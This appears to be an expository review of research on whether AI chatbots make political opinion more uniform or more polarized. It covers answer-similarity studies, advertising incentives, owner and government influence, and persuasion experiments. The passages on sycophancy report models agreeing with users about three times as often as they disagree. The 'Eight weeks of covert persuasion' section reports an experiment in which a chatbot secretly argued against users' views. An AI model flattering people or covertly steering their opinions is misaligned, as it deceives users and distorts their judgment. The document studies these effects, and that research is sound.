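Language models resemble network television in having a few leading suppliers. A reader of Language Log pointed out that the usual models are large and expensive and run in corporate data centers. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) notes that a small number of systems, above all ChatGPT, account for most use.

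Having few suppliers made television uniform only because a channel could broadcast one program at a time. In Steiner's model, a channel that served a minority had to give up its share of the majority audience. A chatbot company can give a conservative and a socialist different answers at the same time and keep both as customers, so even a few companies could offer a range of opinions. Whether they do depends on how they train their models and earn their money.

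Chatbots also lack the captive audience that network news had in Prior's account. A chatbot mostly answers what people ask, so someone with no interest in politics may never hear about it from one. Any convergence would be strongest among people curious enough to ask, who already know more than average.

### Subscriptions and advertising

Kotran thinks the models are accurate because the companies' most important customers are businesses. Lawyers and bankers can't use a tool that tells them what they want to hear. The companies offer much the same models to the public.

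In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, two researchers at Northwestern University, expect the chatbots the public uses to get worse. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of people with free accounts were seeing them. Six weeks after the launch, over 600 advertisers had signed up and advertising was bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that Facebook never set out to polarize people, but it wanted them to spend more time on the site, and divisive posts kept them there. A chatbot company with the same goal would have reason to train its model to agree with people's political grievances.

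Advertising also paid for the American networks' bland news, so advertising alone doesn't divide an audience. But a network had to attract millions of people with one program, while a chatbot can hold each person's attention with a different answer. This makes Brady and Finkel's prediction plausible, but their evidence is the history of social media, not a measured change in ChatGPT's answers.

### Owners and governments

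German radio's political slant reversed within weeks in 1933 because the Nazis took control of it. The owner of a chatbot could also change what it tells a very large number of people, and users might not notice because they see only their own conversations.

Matthews finds Grok reassuring because, he writes, even a model trained by Musk doesn't end up with Musk's politics. Researchers in Sweden found less reassuring results before the country's 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how the researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues, such as whether to reduce taxes. They sorted the roughly 148,000 texts by whether each text favored the proposal, and compared them with the positions of the Swedish parties. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Mistral were usually near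 the middle. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender, and Musk has said that he wants it to be closer to his own views.

The two findings are compatible. Matthews's example is a question of fact about what a video shows, while the Swedish issues are questions about what a government should do. Models from rival companies may well agree on questions of fact and differ on questions of policy, which can't be checked against footage.

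Governments also influence models' answers. Sourati and colleagues mention that the Chinese model Qwen refuses some politically sensitive questions. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study in which Google's Bard, Gemini's predecessor, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. If such differences persist, models could make opinion more uniform within each country and more different between countries, as the catechisms did for churches.

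People who publish the material that chatbots use also have some influence. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that leading chatbots cited partisan websites in summaries that looked like neutral news.

### Models that anyone can adapt

Some companies let anyone download, alter and run their models. In this respect language models are more like the printing press than television. A political party or church that dislikes ChatGPT's answers can take a free model and train it further on texts it chooses, a process called fine-tuning, instead of building a rival from nothing.

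Elbouanani and colleagues tested four free-to-download models in debates. In their original form, the models accepted more arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, even when both users defended the same position. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 52,304 Wikipedia articles, or on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's rival encyclopedia. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely erase the difference between left-wing and right-wing users, or reverse it.

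*From Arse to Elbow* objects to the romantic picture of the press in Burn-Murdoch's article. Early presses were expensive and needed a team of craftsmen, so ordinary people could not use one. The largest free models are similar, since running one takes equipment that few households own. But printing changed religion even though few people owned a press, because printers in many towns would publish what the Church disliked.

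Partisan models widen the range of available answers, but their existence doesn't show that many people use them. On the early web, people could read thousands of extreme sites but mostly visited a few large ones. Chatbot users may also mostly choose a few large services, even when many partisan ones are available.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. They asked 25 models to respond to each request 50 times. They then used a program to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions, and 0 means that the lists are unrelated.

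The average similarity between responses from a single model was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a page about wealth and self-help. DeepSeek and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

It is hard to tell whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and half of those pairs still scored above about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than that study's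 figures suggest. Neither team gave people the same tasks for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the best-known example, in which models are asked to write a metaphor about time. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, and the responses varied more when the prompt asked for more variety. The models can evidently produce unusual ideas, but a user who asks once will probably get the most common one.

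Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, did compare models with people, and on public questions instead of metaphors. They used 195 debates from the *New York Times*, for which the paper had invited several writers to answer the same question, and had five models answer it too. They counted an argument as unique if nobody else in the same group made substantially the same one:

| | Human writers | Language models |
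|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* debates | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, longer *Boston Review* forums | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting arguments among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays that took a strong position on a yes-or-no question | 76.1% | 63.4% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models generated the same advice, which was to keep up essential hygiene but stop worrying about sterility. Two of the nine writers gave much the same advice. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

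The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Editors choose contributors to a debate because they will disagree, so nine random readers would probably have repeated each other more. Kim and colleagues also compared main arguments using one representative answer from each model, which left out its less typical answers. When they asked for a varied set of essays, between 45 and 82 percent of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model. Even so, a typical model produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. All five models together produced 98.1 percent of the arguments shared by several writers, but only 67.8 percent of those made by only one.

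### Same words, different beliefs

All of these studies measure text, and text can become more alike while beliefs stay the same. Sourati and colleagues describe experiments in which language models polished news articles, Reddit posts and personal essays, making it harder to guess the writer's politics, age, gender or personality from the text. A measure like Bertrand and Kamenica's, which is based on how well a program can tell groups apart, would show that the writers had converged, even though their politics had not changed.

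The reverse is possible too. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each ask for help with an argument about immigration, and each gets the most common argument for their own side. Across a million users, the number of distinct arguments falls sharply, but the gap between the two sides stays the same, or grows if people find their own side's argument more convincing when it is well written. Something like this may already happen on social media. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, a 2026 paper, argues that a model helping with a political reply tends to affirm the views in the discussion so far, and that most people discuss politics with others who agree with them. It finds that models polarize ideology while making feelings more moderate.

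This explains how Ghosh and colleagues can blame chatbots for both echo chambers and uniformity without contradicting themselves. Chatbots may repeat each person's opinion back to them, but use the same voice and the same few reasons for everyone who shares that opinion.

Whether the sameness reaches people's beliefs depends on how much they take from the answers, which only experiments on users can show.

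### When agreement is the problem

Not everyone who expects convergence welcomes it. Mihm warns of a new kind of groupthink, because models favor conventional wisdom over minority views. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) is mostly hopeful, but notes that the consensus of the network era also helped the American government wage war in Vietnam on false pretenses.

Part of the worry is statistical. When many people estimate something independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out. When they all rely on the same source, the mistakes point the same way. If each of n people is typically wrong by an amount s, and the correlation between their errors is r, then the typical error of their average is:

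error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If 100 people are each wrong by about 10 points, and their errors are independent, their average is off by only about 1 point. Suppose a chatbot halves everyone's error to 5 points but gives their errors a correlation of 0.25. Their average is then off by about 2.5 points, even though each person is more accurate. Sourati and colleagues cite related evidence that groups of people who reason differently can outperform groups made up of the most able individuals. The danger of relying on the same source is greatest where nobody knows the answer yet. Where the evidence is good, as it is on whether vaccines cause autism, having everyone rely on the same accurate source does little harm.

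Models may also favor whatever already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when the question presented it as existing, but about 34 percent of the time when the question presented the same trade-off as a new proposal. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice on recipes or home heating. Banjo (2026), in *The revenge of Thomas Friedman*, worries that models lead people back to the conventional wisdom of the recent past. She had asked a well-read friend for good business books, and the friend answered with a list from Claude that had Friedman's *The World Is Flat* (2005) at the top.

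Sourati and colleagues conclude that the opinions models express tend to resemble those of Western, liberal, well-educated and well-paid men, so other people's views are more likely to be left out. Some of their evidence is old, including a test in which 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5 gave much less varied answers to questions about values than people from different cultures did. Asking a model to speak for a particular group doesn't reliably correct this. For example, when researchers asked one for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, the answer began by explaining that the speaker couldn't see the border.

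If people publish what models write, companies will train the next models on it. Researchers fear that this will lead to "knowledge collapse", and *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026) reports on research that describes it as a vicious cycle. An example shows when the cycle would be vicious. Suppose 10 percent of the texts on a subject express a minority view, a model expresses that view half as often as its training text does, and the model writes half of all new texts.

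If people keep writing as before, the minority's share falls to 7.5 percent in the first round and then settles at about 6.7 percent. The view becomes less visible but survives because its supporters keep expressing it. If people instead adopt opinions in proportion to how often they read them, the share falls by a quarter every round and is below 0.6 percent after ten rounds. Losses build up in a similar way in Blasutto and de la Croix's model of Church censorship.

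Real societies probably lie between these two cases. People learn some things from work, neighbors and their own experience rather than from models, and some groups would deliberately keep their own texts in circulation. The views most at risk would be those that few people hold strongly enough to write down again.

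## What conversations with language models do to people's views

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) surveyed 4,088 Americans before and after they used a chatbot, to find out whether it changed their views. The study covered six models and 65 policy proposals. The researchers chose proposals that citizens had already debated in deliberative polls, so they could compare talking to a chatbot with talking to other people.

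The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the survey again. The 65 proposals came from four American polls between 2019 and 2023 and dealt with taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave.

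Hewitt and colleagues assigned each participant one topic and one model (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). About three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners, not to persuade anyone.

Participants who discussed a topic changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. Some of this change occurred because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. But average opinion on a proposal also tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues found no such link among the people who had talked about travel, so discussing the issue probably caused it. They take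 this as a sign that the models influence people in a broadly desirable way.

The effects on opinion diversity were less like those of deliberation:

| Change on a 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of views | −0.13 | +0.11 (political proposals), +0.10 (proposals about chatbots) |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

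The change of 0.03 in the partisan gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The standard deviation rose reliably between the two surveys, but not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07). If the discussions had no effect on the spread of views, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The discussions with the models therefore did not bring people's opinions together, and may have pushed them slightly apart.

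The six models had much the same effects, which fits Matthews's argument that rival chatbots give people similar answers. Participants noticed differences between the models and rated GPT-5 less enjoyable than most of the others. However, only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences in how the models changed opinions.

### How the average can shift while views spread out

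An example with two Republicans and two Democrats shows how chatbots and deliberation could move average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on its spread. All the numbers are invented:

| | Start | After a chatbot | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2 and 6 | 2 and 8 | 4 and 7 |
| Democrats | 4 and 8 | 5 and 9 | 5 and 8 |
| Average of all four | 5 | 6 | 6 |
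| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gap between the parties | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A formula for the variance explains the difference:

new variance = old variance + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of starting views and changes

The covariance is positive if people who start with high scores tend to move up more than others, and negative if they tend to move up less. In the example, the new variance is 5 + 0.5 + 2 = 7.5 after the chatbot and 5 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5 after the poll. The variance of the changes is positive whenever people react differently to similar conversations, so their views spread out unless people at the two ends tend to move back toward the rest.

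People with extreme views have to listen to opponents in a deliberative poll, but they may resist a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them from a particular political standpoint. Moderates seemed easier to convince, while some people with more extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. If most people move toward a chatbot's position and its firmest opponents don't, the average shifts and those opponents end up further from everyone else. This may explain the wider spread in the larger study, but the evidence comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations.

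### Chatbots that flatter

Hewitt and colleagues suggest a different explanation, sycophancy, though they did not test it. Two people who disagree will hear objections from each other, but if each consults a chatbot instead, both may hear that they have a point.

Chatbots tend to agree with people. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) fed 333 opinions adapted from tweets to five models, most of them now very old. The models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 2,405 people that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

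Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this result comes from comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to be the opposite, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. In their own experiment, they gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. Some chatbots had ordinary instructions, and others were told to help people feel confident about their first idea.

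The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised favored the user's first idea. Yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences, and 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to drive decisions apart.

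Conlon and Schwardmann think that people take the flattery into account. Someone used to hearing five arguments for their idea and three against it will notice if a chatbot lists four of each, and may reasonably conclude that the idea is weaker than they thought. The theory fits another of their findings, that people who used AI at least once a week converged more than those who used it less. The ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with right answers, so they evidently learned something from it.

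They also looked for signs that sycophancy will get worse. The first replies of 102 other models were about as sycophantic as those of the study's ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend over time. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that users prefer flattering chatbots, but people may like some flattery and dislike a lot of it.

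Few of the thirty tasks resembled politics, and most people have no prior commitment to a view on how to divide three dollars. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers four political topics, including gun rights and abortion, in three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Participants stated their views and how certain they were before random assignment (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on people's political attitudes in these experiments, while models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did.

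So ordinary levels of flattery alone are unlikely to explain the wider spread that Hewitt and colleagues found. The decision experiment doesn't contradict their finding either, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between two groups. That distance can shrink while total variance grows, if people within each group react differently.

### Asking a chatbot or searching the web

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have looked somewhere else, so its effect depends partly on what it replaces. In arguing for convergence, Mihm assumes that people who use a search engine click around until they find something they like.

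In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Before and after the research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

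Researching a topic with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. Both groups also moved toward progressive opinions on the topics they researched, by similar amounts. The main difference was that chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in two American samples. People who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

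In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told a model either to support whatever the participant already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on participants' beliefs. People checking facts may be harder to sway than people discussing their opinions.

These results weaken Mihm's argument, because people who clicked through search results did not end up with detectably more varied beliefs about the facts than chatbot users did. But the researchers paid participants to investigate a set topic. Outside the trial, the same people might stop at the first headline they liked, or never look the topic up.

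A chatbot can also shift opinions without being instructed to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people read accurate history summaries that chatbots had written in answer to neutral questions. The summaries still subtly changed readers' social and political opinions, presumably through what they emphasized.

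### Choosing a partisan fact-checker

People can also choose chatbots that share their politics, as many cable viewers chose news channels. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) examined what happens when they do, using two fact-checking chatbots built from the same model. One was instructed to reflect a left-leaning outlook and drew on outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*. The other had a right-leaning outlook and drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again.

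In the first study, 412 people used a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one, each for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose between the two. Liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot 89 percent of the time, and conservatives chose the right-leaning one 64 percent of the time. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, both chatbots used | Average change in trust, one chosen |
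|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly believed the chatbot's verdict on a headline, whatever its politics. They were slightly less willing to believe a chatbot they saw as politically distant, but only when the headline was true and favored the other side. The study had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but repetition can't explain the changes, because trust in a headline rose or fell depending on the verdict.

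Choosing their own chatbot did not drive people's beliefs far apart here because both chatbots usually gave the same verdict. Each was right about 80 to 91 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had told both to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes wherever possible. A party or media company that built its own chatbot could leave out that instruction. People also believed the wrong verdicts, so liberals and conservatives might then come to disagree about the facts by trusting the chatbots they had chosen.

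### Chatbots with instructions to argue

Many of the best-known results about AI and political opinion come from chatbots that researchers instructed to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, uses a typical design. Each person rates a political issue from 0 to 100, talks to a model that uses one of eight persuasive strategies, and immediately rates the issue again. Such trials measure how persuasive a model can be. Hewitt and colleagues describe the effects of their discussion partners as modest by comparison.

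This distinction matters for a study that Mihm cites as evidence that people who discuss politics with chatbots become more moderate. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Hruschka and Appel asked participants for their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and picked the issue on which each person was most extreme. Some participants then discussed that issue with a chatbot, and others talked to one about firefighters.

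The political chatbots had instructions to argue against the participant's view. Some did so bluntly, while others acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. Both styles left people about 0.3 standard deviations less extreme than the conversation about firefighters did, although the difference was not statistically significant in the first experiment alone.

The chatbot's style made more difference to how people felt about their opponents. People who had argued with the attentive chatbot rated those who disagreed with them 0.23 standard deviations more warmly than the firefighter group did, and 0.55 more warmly than people who had argued with the blunt chatbot. This suggests that blunt arguments made people's views less extreme but left people colder toward the other side.

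*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also found that AI persuasion reduced polarization in two American trials. Together with Hruschka and Appel's study, this is good evidence that someone could build a chatbot to moderate people's views. But it provides little evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because ChatGPT doesn't normally single out a person's strongest opinion and argue against it.

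In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. In real life, people from the other party are usually also the ones who disagree, so it is hard to know whether people react to the party or to the disagreement.

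The two surprising combinations reduced affective polarization, compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed:

- When a chatbot from the other party agreed, the gap in warmth between the parties fell by 5.3 points from an average of 47.5, mostly because people felt warmer toward the other side.
- When a chatbot from their own party disagreed, the gap fell by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt cooler toward their own side.

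In both cases people also thought the parties were closer together on the issue. Their own opinions on it did not change. When 1,627 of them answered another survey at least a month later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's owner could secretly change its users' opinions. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 registered voters used to plan trips, look things up and ask whatever else they liked. They gave the voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly assigned them to three groups.

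For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

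| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes toward basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the passages or replies about basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but the shift across all three questions about basic income was just large enough to detect.

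The chatbot rarely made its covert arguments, mentioning basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers therefore added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but four in ten people still never saw one.

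This can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Timing accounts for some of the rest. People answered the survey right after the open conversation, but a passing remark about basic income might have come weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last day, the effect was 0.099, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. A couple of sentences in an answer about something else are probably much less persuasive than a real argument.

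These users were also more likely than the others to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing customers and giving outsiders more evidence of what it was doing.

The experiment measured persuasion rather than diversity. The chatbot argued against each person's view, so a large effect would have moved supporters and opponents of basic income toward each other. An owner who wanted the public to adopt a policy would more likely have the chatbot argue for it to everyone, which could change the average opinion without reducing the spread of opinions.

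### Ordinary use

Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. On Velez and colleagues' service, immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. They also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about 5.75 percent were about politics, policy and social issues in general.

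Even so, many people may occasionally ask about politics. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. Someone who asks two questions about the parties and two hundred about recipes and spreadsheets would count toward that 13 percent but would barely change the share of conversations that are political.

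None of these trials followed people who used chatbots by choice for months. Velez and colleagues came closest, but they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. All three of their groups used a chatbot, so the results can't show how using an ordinary chatbot compares with not using one. Most of the other trials surveyed people within minutes of a single conversation. None of the trials compared chatbots with social media, which is the comparison that Matthews and Burn-Murdoch care about most.

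Surveys of people who already use chatbots don't supply the missing evidence. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, who said AI was much less likely than social media to make them doubt their beliefs. 77 percent wanted it to be better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. But in the trial by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44 percent of participants said one ten-minute discussion had changed their views. The answers may differ because people seldom choose to have such discussions, or because they don't notice when their beliefs change gradually.

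Trials like these also do not measure any effect on people who never use chatbots. A campaign worker might use one to write a speech, or a journalist to summarize a dispute, and the result would reach voters who have never opened ChatGPT. The Facebook trials had the same limitation.
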